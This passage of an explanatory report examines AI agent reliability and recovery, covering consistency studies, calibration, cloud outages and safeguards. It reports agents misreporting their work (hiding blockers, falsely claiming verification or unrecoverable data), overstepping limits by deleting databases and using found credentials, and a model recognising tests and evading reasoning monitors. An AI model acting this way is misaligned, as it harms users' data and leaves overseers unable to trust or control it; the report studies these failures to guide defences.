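A company that has one AI model review another's work relies on the same kind of redundancy. Neither of the 2026 studies tested models as reviewers, and reviewing may be easier than writing because a reviewer can pick out one suspicious case and work through it. Still, a model is likely to have trouble spotting a mistake it would have made itself.

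Melliar-Smith's formula for recovery blocks gives an idea of how much shared failures matter. Suppose one model gets 5% of its tasks wrong, and a second model reviews the work and misses one error in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 0.5% of tasks end up wrong and unnoticed. But if three of those five percentage points come from misunderstandings that both models share, and the reviewer misses all of these and one in ten of the rest, then 3% + 0.1 × 2%, or 3.2%, get through. The reviewer catches about a third of the errors, although a reader of its score on a general test might expect it to catch nine-tenths.

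A company should therefore test a reviewer on actual mistakes by the first model. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test can establish that joint failures are rare enough for an airliner, but an ordinary business can learn a lot from a few hundred known errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors made by people but 40% of those made by the first model, the company should rely on the 40% figure.

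The experiments also suggest how to choose a reviewer. A second copy of the same model with a new prompt is the weakest option. A model from another developer is better, though the circle mistake shows that models from different developers can share an error. Littlewood and Miller's argument supports using a check that works in a completely different way, because it is likely to fail on different cases. For code, that could mean running it on inputs with known answers or through a proof checker. For the shop's refund agent, a customer's message that misleads the first model may also mislead a second, but a query to the warehouse database will show whether the parcel has arrived.

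Disagreement between two models is useful even when nobody knows which is right. On the Gothenburg railway, a disagreement turned the signals red regardless of which program had failed, and a company can likewise pass a disputed case to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially on hard cases. In the example with the hard inputs, a second program would have been right in nine out of ten of the first one's failures, and the disagreement would have revealed them. In the tenth, both would have been wrong, and if they gave the same wrong answer, comparing them would not have revealed the failure.

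## Whether an AI agent's failures can be noticed and predicted

When two models agree on a wrong answer, the error goes unnoticed until something else reveals it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already travelled. He paid full price, flew to the funeral and discovered the mistake when the airline refused the refund. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nothing in the chatbot's answer indicated doubt.

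A crash is easier to handle than a wrong answer because it gives a signal. For example, a Tandem processor that halted stopped sending its regular messages. When an AI agent politely promises a customer the wrong refund, there is no such signal, so recovery doesn't begin until a person notices the mistake.

Noticing an AI agent's failures can take days, even if people are looking for them. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 orders a day, and a change to the product list makes it misprice 1% of them. If the agent crashed on those orders, the staff would know within the hour. If it instead sends out ten plausible but wrong invoices a day, and the staff check 20 orders at random, they have an 18% chance each day of finding a wrong one. On average this will take them five or six days, and by then about 55 customers will have received a wrong invoice.

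Agents cope fairly well with faults that produce an error message. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models lost little accuracy. Some lost more when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. The researchers found this counterintuitive, but it makes sense if agents depend on a signal that something has gone wrong. An agent can try again or use another tool after a timeout, but it has no reason to suspect a problem when it misreads "Friday AM". An agent can also hide a visible fault, for example by treating a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find.

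### Retrying needs a checker

Many agents give different results from one run to the next, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, as it did for Tandem's passing faults. But Tandem's system detected that the first attempt had failed. If an agent proposes a refund of $40 on one run and $65 on the next, the difference shows only that at least one answer is wrong. A majority vote over more runs helps only if the runs don't make the same mistake.

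Researchers use two measures that show how much depends on the checker. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The first figure is the chance that a user with a perfect checker gets a correct result from five attempts. The second is the chance that every result is correct when a company gives the agent the same task each day of a five-day week and uses the results without checking them.

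An agent like the one that failed only on gift-card purchases can have the same average by always succeeding on nine out of ten tasks and always failing on the other one.

| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of five runs (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |
| All five runs (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |

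Retrying does nothing for the second agent, however good the checker is.

Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a share g of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p) × g / (p + (1 − p) × g)

If the agent is right 90% of the time and the checker misses one wrong answer in ten, 1.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% without a checker. If the agent is right only 10% of the time on a harder task, 47% of the answers accepted by the same checker are wrong. Each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker. A high pass@k on hard problems is therefore weak evidence of what users will receive, unless the checker is something like a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong answer.

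### Long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, multiplying the success rates gives it a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before. If that assumption is wrong, the true chance can be much higher or lower.

Mistakes may cluster in a few tasks. Suppose the agent misunderstands an instruction in one task out of ten and gets half of that task's steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes 90% of its tasks rather than 36%.

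The risk may also grow as a task goes on. If an agent's accuracy per step is 99% for the first 50 steps and 97% for the next 50, it has a 13% chance of completing all 100. Someone who had tested only the early steps would predict 37%. Microsoft had this problem in 2023 with its Bing chatbot, which became argumentative and made things up in long conversations. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

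The simple product also ignores mistakes that the agent repairs itself, and the work this takes depends on how soon the agent notices them. With a perfect check only at the end, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would need 2.7 attempts on average to complete a task of 100 steps, or about 270 steps in total. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 101. A check at the end also comes too late if an early mistake has already sent money or deleted a file. For all these reasons, measuring the success rate of single steps is a poor substitute for running the whole task many times.

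### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues ran whole tasks repeatedly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database.

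Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The errors had made agents look worse at judging their own work than they were, because an agent that solved a task and was confident about it appeared overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then tested it with five rewordings of each task, with failing tools, and with harmless changes such as a different date format or order of fields. For each kind of disturbance, they divided the agent's accuracy under that disturbance by its normal accuracy. An agent that solved 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% when reworded would score 0.9.

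They measured outcome consistency, or how far repeated runs of a task agree, with this formula:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, and the sum runs over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures predictability rather than skill. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would still average 0.2 over five runs, since four or five of the runs sometimes have the same result by luck. A score of 0.2 is therefore close to the worst possible in practice.

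All 15 models had only modest outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably improve on it across both sets of tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs can vary more.

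The variation is surprising because the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remained because computers round their results, and the rounding can change with the order of a calculation, which depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, after which the two runs diverge.

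### Knowing which answers to doubt

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could flag which of its answers people should check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and judged its replies in two ways.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks succeeds on about 80 of them. To illustrate the danger of poor calibration, the researchers imagine a team whose system blocks a code change whenever an agent is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the system will block dozens of good changes.

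Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A perfect score is 1, and random guesses would score about 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated and still give no indication of which of its answers are wrong. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds for a shop and gets 100 wrong, and the staff have time to check 200. If it reports 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the staff can only choose which refunds to check at random. They catch about 20 of the errors, and about 80 reach customers. Suppose a second agent also makes 100 errors, but 80 of them are among the 200 refunds it is least confident about. If the staff check those 200, only 20 errors reach customers. This works even if the second agent is always overconfident,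 because the staff use its confidence only to rank the refunds.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones. So a new model's confidence scores may match its average success rate more closely and still not show which answers are wrong. For a software team, most of the practical value is in knowing which answers are wrong.

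The newer models also broke far fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a caller's identity before changing a booking. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers checked the whole record of each conversation, not just the result, because an agent that skips the identity check will usually be talking to the right person. If they had checked only the result, they would have counted that conversation as a success and missed a weakness that a fraudster could use.

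Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to disturbances and the quality of confidence estimates into one score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. To rate the confidence estimates, they subtracted the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), from 1, so that higher is better.

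That choice probably inflates the newer models' scores. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although it is no better at identifying its failures. Some of the measured gain in reliability could therefore reflect higher accuracy, which makes the slow rise of the overall score more striking.

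The evidence has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used only two sets of tasks, and only one agent program per set to connect the model to its tools, so a better program might have given different results. Another AI model, which can make mistakes, judged whether agents had broken the rules. The choice of measures was partly subjective. Turning off randomness may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. With only 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for almost 4% of the result, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available.

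Some uses don't need a consistent agent. Someone looking for ideas, for example, wants different ones each time. People who review an agent's work before using it can also tolerate more failures, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became popular before they were reliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable when it works on its own.

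### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models have taken a consistency test that involves no tools. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front aren't steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

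The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every original had to be simple, familiar and embarrassing to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to have failed it at least once in four attempts. Because the questions were chosen for known weak spots, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet with several attempts allowed, each of the five got at least one right answer in every family, so they were able to answer correctly but did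 not do so consistently.

A perfect checker would therefore have raised their scores to 100%, but a program that could reliably check the number of mugs could count them itself. For questions like these, a company has to depend on the model being right the first time.

Multiplication explains most of the fall. At 97% per try, four independent answers would all be right only 88.5% of the time. The exam is good evidence that a high score on single tries hides a lot of failure, but weaker evidence that consistency is a separate problem from accuracy. If accuracy on a single try reached 99.9%, four independent answers would all be right 99.6% of the time, and the gap between one try and four would nearly disappear.

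Progress may be slower for some kinds of question than others. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. This should concern a company whose agent reads photographs of damaged parcels more than one whose agent reads emails. Kelly and colleagues excluded agents so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools. An agent has to repeat this performance over many steps and then report accurately on what it did.

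### Obstacles that go unreported

GPT-6.2 Astra did well on the exam, but in some tests its reports on its own work were less dependable than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, a cheaper model released with it, more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this problem under "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

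Suppose a firm asks an agent to compare a month's invoices with the bank's records, but the file of bank records is missing. An ordinary program would stop with an error. An agent may instead check only the invoices, find nothing odd and report that the accounts are in order, without mentioning the error it received. Conventional programs also ignored errors in some of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, but an agent can also write a convincing report.

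An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, similarly added a statement to a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had not. After the user questioned this, the model found that its script simply contained the expected answer.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If so, part of the problem may be poor reporting habits, which are easier to correct than a tendency to conceal. A company can also avoid relying on the agent's account, because the program that runs the agent's tools already records every failed call and can attach the list to the agent's report. The list would reveal the missing file, but not a problem that produces no error, such as a file of bank records for the wrong month.

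Some of OpenAI's other results suggest that tests and monitors may become less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, highlights two of them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that things are getting worse. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

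It is hard to say how far recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and an unchanged score could also mean that nothing has changed. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failures in ordinary use are harder to predict. OpenAI concedes more generally in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

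### What would show that capability closes the gap

Optimists predict that better models will make these problems too rare to matter. Repeating the agent experiment with current models on new tasks, including much longer ones, would test this directly. If they are right, pass^5 and pass@5 should both be close to 100%, and rewording a request should make no difference. Agreement between the two scores would not be enough, because they also agree when an agent always fails at the same tasks. For unattended work where one failure in 1,000 is too many, the agent would need about 3,000 representative runs without a failure, and someone would have to check them all.

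Short of that, the number to watch is how many errors nobody catches, which can rise even as accuracy improves. The shop's second agent got 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong, but its confidence estimates let the staff find 80 of them, so 20 reached customers. Suppose a newer agent gets only 30 wrong but is equally confident about every refund, so the staff have to check at random. Checking 200 refunds catches about six errors, and about 24 reach customers. The newer agent would have to get more than 97.5% of refunds right for fewer errors to reach customers than with the second agent.

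## Whether the damage can be limited and undone

The harm from an error that nobody catches depends on how far its effects spread and whether anyone can reverse them. A shop that overcharges a customer by $20 can return the money the next day. If its website fails during the biggest sale of the year, it cannot get the lost hours back, but it may be able to keep part of the site working. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means giving reduced but useful service when full service is impossible.

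### An online shop under overload

Suppose the sale brings the shop several times its usual traffic. To show a product page, a web server looks up the remaining stock in a database, which begins to slow down under the load. Each waiting page uses some of the web server's memory and connections. Eventually the server has none left, even for customers who only want to read the returns policy.

A time limit on each request prevents this. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, explains how the company's engineers choose the limit. They decide what share of healthy requests they are willing to abandon, such as 0.1%, and set the limit at the time within which the other 99.9% normally finish. If that time is 200 milliseconds, the shop gives up on one healthy request in 1,000. A much shorter limit would be risky, because a slight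 slowdown could push most requests past it.

The web server can send a failed request again. If 1% of requests fail for unrelated, temporary reasons, three attempts reduce failures to one in a million. But each retry adds to the database's load when it has the least spare capacity. AWS's engineers therefore make the server wait longer before each new attempt, and add a random delay so that thousands of servers don't all retry at once. This also makes the customer wait. Each payment also needs a unique number, like the requests from Tandem's terminals, so that a retry doesn't charge the card twice.

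If most requests still fail, a circuit breaker can stop the server from sending them. AWS describes three states. While the breaker is closed, requests pass normally. If failures or delays exceed a threshold, it opens and blocks all requests. After a pause it becomes half-open and lets a few through as a test, then closes if they succeed. This gives the database time to recover, but the breaker also blocks requests that would have worked. For example, if lookups for a popular new product overload only the part of the database that covers names from A to H, a single breaker would also hide the stock levels of products from I to Z. Separate breakers for each part avoid this but take more work to set up and test.

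The shop can also reject its less important requests, which engineers call load shedding. Yanacek, in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, distinguishes throughput, the number of requests sent to a server, from goodput, the number it answers correctly and in time. An overloaded server can be constantly busy and still have a goodput near zero, because customers have given up by the time it replies. Rejecting some requests immediately keeps the rest fast. The shop might first reject requests from programs that index its pages for search engines, since they can return at night. It should also favour customers who are paying over those who have just arrived, or many customers will start orders they can't finish.

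A request that reaches a server deep inside a large system may not show whether it came from a paying customer or a background job. Google's *Handling Overload* describes solving this by labeling each request with one of four levels of importance and copying the label to every further request it causes.

Load shedding can cause problems for the shop beyond the rejected requests. Refusing a request takes processor time, and Google warns that refusals alone can overload a server. Google's programs therefore hold back some of their own requests once they have sent about twice as many as the server has accepted. Yanacek adds that shedding can hide the need for more servers. If the shop adds servers only when the existing ones reach a certain load, and shedding keeps them just below it, the new ones never start. Response times may even look excellent, because when the shop rejects 60% of requests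 within a few milliseconds, the median response time is that of a rejection.

Finally, the shop can give a stored or simpler answer. It might show the stock level from ten minutes ago, or a list of bestsellers instead of personal recommendations. Google may search only part of its data when it is short of capacity. If the main database is down, AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests reading from copies and holding customers' changes in a queue until the database returns. These answers are less accurate, so the shop may sell the last coat twice or confirm an order it later has to cancel. Most shops would accept a few cancelled orders, but a hospital could less easily accept an out-of-date list of a patient's allergies.

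### When the protection causes the outage

Amazon learned around 2001 that a backup way of getting an answer can do more harm than giving no answer. Its website had begun to show delivery times beside every product. The data came from a supply-chain database that could not handle the website's traffic, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* reports that if a cache failed, the web server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which took down the whole website and stopped work in Amazon's warehouses worldwide, since they used the same database.

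Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times. AWS now almost never uses fallbacks of this kind, because they run rarely, are hard to test, and start working when the system is already in trouble. Yuan and colleagues found similar weaknesses in error-handling code. AWS prefers to run both the main method and the spare all the time, so that engineers learn early if the spare is broken.

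Google's use of simpler answers, which seems to conflict with this advice, reduces the load on an overloaded system by searching less data, whereas Amazon's fallback sent more work to the part least able to do it. Moving traffic has the same danger as Amazon's fallback. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how sending a failed cluster's requests to a healthy one can overload that cluster too and spread the failure within a couple of minutes.

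Of the protections against failure, retries most often make an outage worse. Large services are often built in layers, each calling the one below. If five layers each try a failing request three times, one customer's click can become 3⁵, or 243, requests to the database at the bottom. Engineers call this a retry storm. AWS's usual remedy is to let only one layer retry.

A retry storm can continue after its cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Some event pushes a busy system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the event ends.

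Suppose the shop's database can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A brief network fault creates a backlog, so every request waits longer than its time limit. The web servers try each request three times, which turns 800 requests a second into 2,400. The database still processes 1,000 a second, but all its answers arrive too late to use. The shop stays down even though the network has recovered and customer demand hasn't risen. To recover, it would have to stop the retries or turn away customers until fewer than 333 new requests arrived each second.

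Google limits retries to 10% of each program's requests. With that limit, the database would receive about 880 requests a second and could clear the backlog by itself. AWS uses a similar quota that allows a program one retry for every 10 or 100 successful requests.

Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, explains in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* why companies drift into this danger. A team that checks its error rate every week will see it fall after adding retries, because retries hide small, passing faults. Retries also make a large outage more likely, but the weekly figures don't show that. Brooker thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was, since people in other fields, such as control engineering, had long known about such behaviour. He also distrusts some of their remedies, because special rules that apply only during overload put the system into a state that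 engineers find hard to reason about.

Efficiency has a similar effect. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Companies run their systems this way on purpose because they would otherwise have to pay for capacity they seldom use.

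Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers recovered from more than half of the 22 by directly reducing the load. The reports are good evidence that retries can prolong an outage, but they cover only outages serious enough for a company to explain in public. They leave out the far larger number of small errors that retries fix without anyone noticing.

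It is hard to know in advance which systems are vulnerable. Bronson and colleagues considered protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models with simulations to predict the conditions in which a service could get stuck. The paper demonstrates this on a simple example, not on a system as complicated as AWS's.

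### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book.

One program drew up plans of which addresses to list, and three others independently put the plans into effect. Having three protected AWS if one crashed, but it also made it possible for them to overwrite each other's work. One of the three fell unusually far behind while applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another program had installed a much newer plan, and the slow program overwrote it. The faster program then deleted old plans, including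 the one that had just come into use, and left the entry with no addresses. The software could not repair this by itself.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. The disruption lasted almost 12 more hours, mainly because of problems during recovery.

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management system regularly checks each machine to renew a "lease" on it. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was down. Customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS could not start a new one on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits Bronson and colleagues' description, since the failure continued after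 its original cause had gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system to empty its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, run health checks to decide which servers to use. Servers failed a check while they waited for their settings and passed a later one, so the load balancers kept removing working equipment and putting it back. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching the safeguard off.

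AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had built it to ignore an account-checking system if that system failed, but the checking system returned invalid answers instead of an error, so the site locked out legitimate customers. Following Gray's advice that a part should either work properly or stop would have helped.

AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and slow incoming work when queues grow long. It also promised to regularly test the lease recovery that had failed. The new limit makes sense because the safeguard that removes unhealthy servers is designed for cases where only a few fail together. But in a real mass failure, the limit may cause a load balancer to keep sending some customers to broken servers.

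### A quick reversal that came too late

A company can often avoid such a recovery by releasing a change to a few users first. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, released new versions of its program to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent frequent updates about new kinds of attack to all customers at once, because it classed these updates as configuration data rather than code.

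On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed over 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. The new update required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

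The company had tested this feature, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place. A separate program that checked updates before release wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be present. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked well in March and April, which made the engineers more confident than they should have been, since the 21st value was still untested.

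CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update. Many of those that had received it crashed at every startup before they could download a correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the machines to be back online.

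If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of these machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. As a result, most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. That delay could matter if the attack is fast-moving, but an hour's wait is a small harm compared with ten days of repairs.

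Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and visibly, such as crashes. Any trial shorter than 248 days would have missed the Boeing 787's counter fault, and a small trial of the agent that mispriced 1% of orders might have looked normal for days.

### Actions that reach outside the system

Damage from AI agents is harder to undo because many of their actions affect people and systems outside the company's control. Gray's transactions can reverse a half-finished bank transfer because the system has kept the old balances and nobody else has acted on the new ones. When an agent pays a supplier, the supplier may spend the money before anyone tries to reverse the payment. Deleting a backup is irreversible for a different reason, since it destroys the company's record of the earlier data.

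When a company cannot reverse an action, it can sometimes take another that compensates for it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea for databases in 1987. They paired each step of a long job with a compensating action, and if a later step failed, the system carried out the compensating actions in reverse order. Suppose an agent pays $300 for a flight and then finds that every hotel is full. It can compensate by cancelling the flight, perhaps for a $50 fee. Finding a hotel first would have avoided the fee, so it helps to put the least reversible step last. Some actions have no good compensation. If a company emails a patient's records to a stranger, for example, it can apologise but cannot undo the disclosure.

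A dry run avoids some of these mistakes by showing what an agent would do without doing it. Before deleting old customer accounts, for example, the agent would list them for a person or another program to check. Somebody has to build this feature into each tool and read the results. The list can also go out of date. If a customer on it places an order before the deletion begins, the agent may delete an active account. The slow program at AWS caused a similar problem by relying on an outdated check.

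Companies can also delay deletion. A command to delete a database then only hides it, and the system erases it a month later unless someone objects. A company that deletes a terabyte a day would need about 30 terabytes of extra storage. Personal data would also remain for a month after a customer asks the company to remove it, so privacy rules may limit the delay.

Narrow permissions prevent some actions altogether. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted program. They want separate software to enforce the limits, so that the agent cannot waive them. If a shop's refund agent can spend at most $500 a day, the shop can lose no more than that through refunds, and it can rely on this without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. The limit will also block legitimate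 refunds on busy days when customers are owed more than $500, and staff may be tempted to raise it until it no longer protects the shop.

Permissions matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because agents can find their own fallbacks. If a password doesn't work, an ordinary program reports an error or tries whatever its programmer specified. An agent may search the computer for another password. This can be useful, but nobody has tested the fallback, and the agent effectively has the access granted by every password it can find.

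Human approval is the most flexible safeguard, but it takes the most time when used often. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each, the checks take more than eight hours. If only 20 of the actions are hard to reverse, checking just those takes ten minutes. Asking less often also makes each check more useful because, like the Therac-25's operators, someone who has approved 500 harmless commands may well approve the next one even if it is harmful.

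### Three deletions

Three incidents show what can happen when these safeguards are missing. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

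Replit had not safeguarded the live database by separating it from the one used for development. Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing blocked the agent from running a command that violated it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate the two databases automatically. Replit also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without letting the agent make any. The agent's false claim about recovery was also dangerous, because a less persistent customer might have given up on data that was still there.

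PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent was working on a test system when it hit a credentials problem. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest separate copy was about three months old.

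Crane said that PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. A key limited to web addresses would have stopped the agent, and a recent backup elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, but the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data, although that interface gave no sign that recovery was possible, and added the delay there as well.

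In September 2026 another coding agent deleted 48,000 files, so it must have been running without an effective limit on bulk deletion. A rule that paused it after 100 deletions would have given someone a chance to stop it, and would rarely interrupt normal work because few programming tasks require deleting more than a handful of files. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files, can also reverse a deletion like this if it covers all the files and keeps a copy where the agent cannot delete it.

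These safeguards long predate AI agents. System administrators already separated test data from live data and kept backups elsewhere, because people also delete the wrong things. Agents make such mistakes more dangerous mainly because they work faster and try things that a cautious employee would ask about first.

### What is known about recovery

Calculating an accident rate from incidents like these requires a count of the tasks that went well, which is missing, so Pan and colleagues use the incidents only to classify causes. Reporting is also uneven, because people post about a deleted database but seldom about an agent that was about to delete one and stopped.

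Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or backup software do not solve this problem. Managers who have had an outage are more likely to answer, and the seller gains if the results look worrying. "Caused by AI" can also mean anything from an agent acting alone to a person approving faulty code that a model suggested. Without a comparison with outages from human work, even an accurate survey could not show that AI had made matters worse.

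Experiments on undoing an agent's work are more informative. In 2025 Yinfang Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS may take only actions it can undo. If a repair leaves the service in a worse state, it reverses the repair and tries something else. Chen and colleagues reported that STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests. The result suggests that undo can make agents more capable as well as safer, since they can try repairs that might fail. But STRATUS also differed from the earlier agents in other ways, and its rule excludes the irreversible payments and messages that cause the most difficulty.

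A company can measure its ability to recover more easily than the chance of a rare accident. It can delete a copy of its database, restore it from the backup, and record how long this takes and what is missing. If 30 drills all succeed, the chance of a failed recovery is below 10% with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule, provided the drills resemble a real emergency. The person restoring the data should therefore have only what would survive an agent's worst mistake. At PocketOS, a drill that assumed the loss of the whole storage volume would have revealed that the newest backup stored outside that volume was months old.

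## Who pays when software fails

Backups and approvals limit the damage a failure can do. With most software, the customer bears the remaining loss under the licence they accepted.

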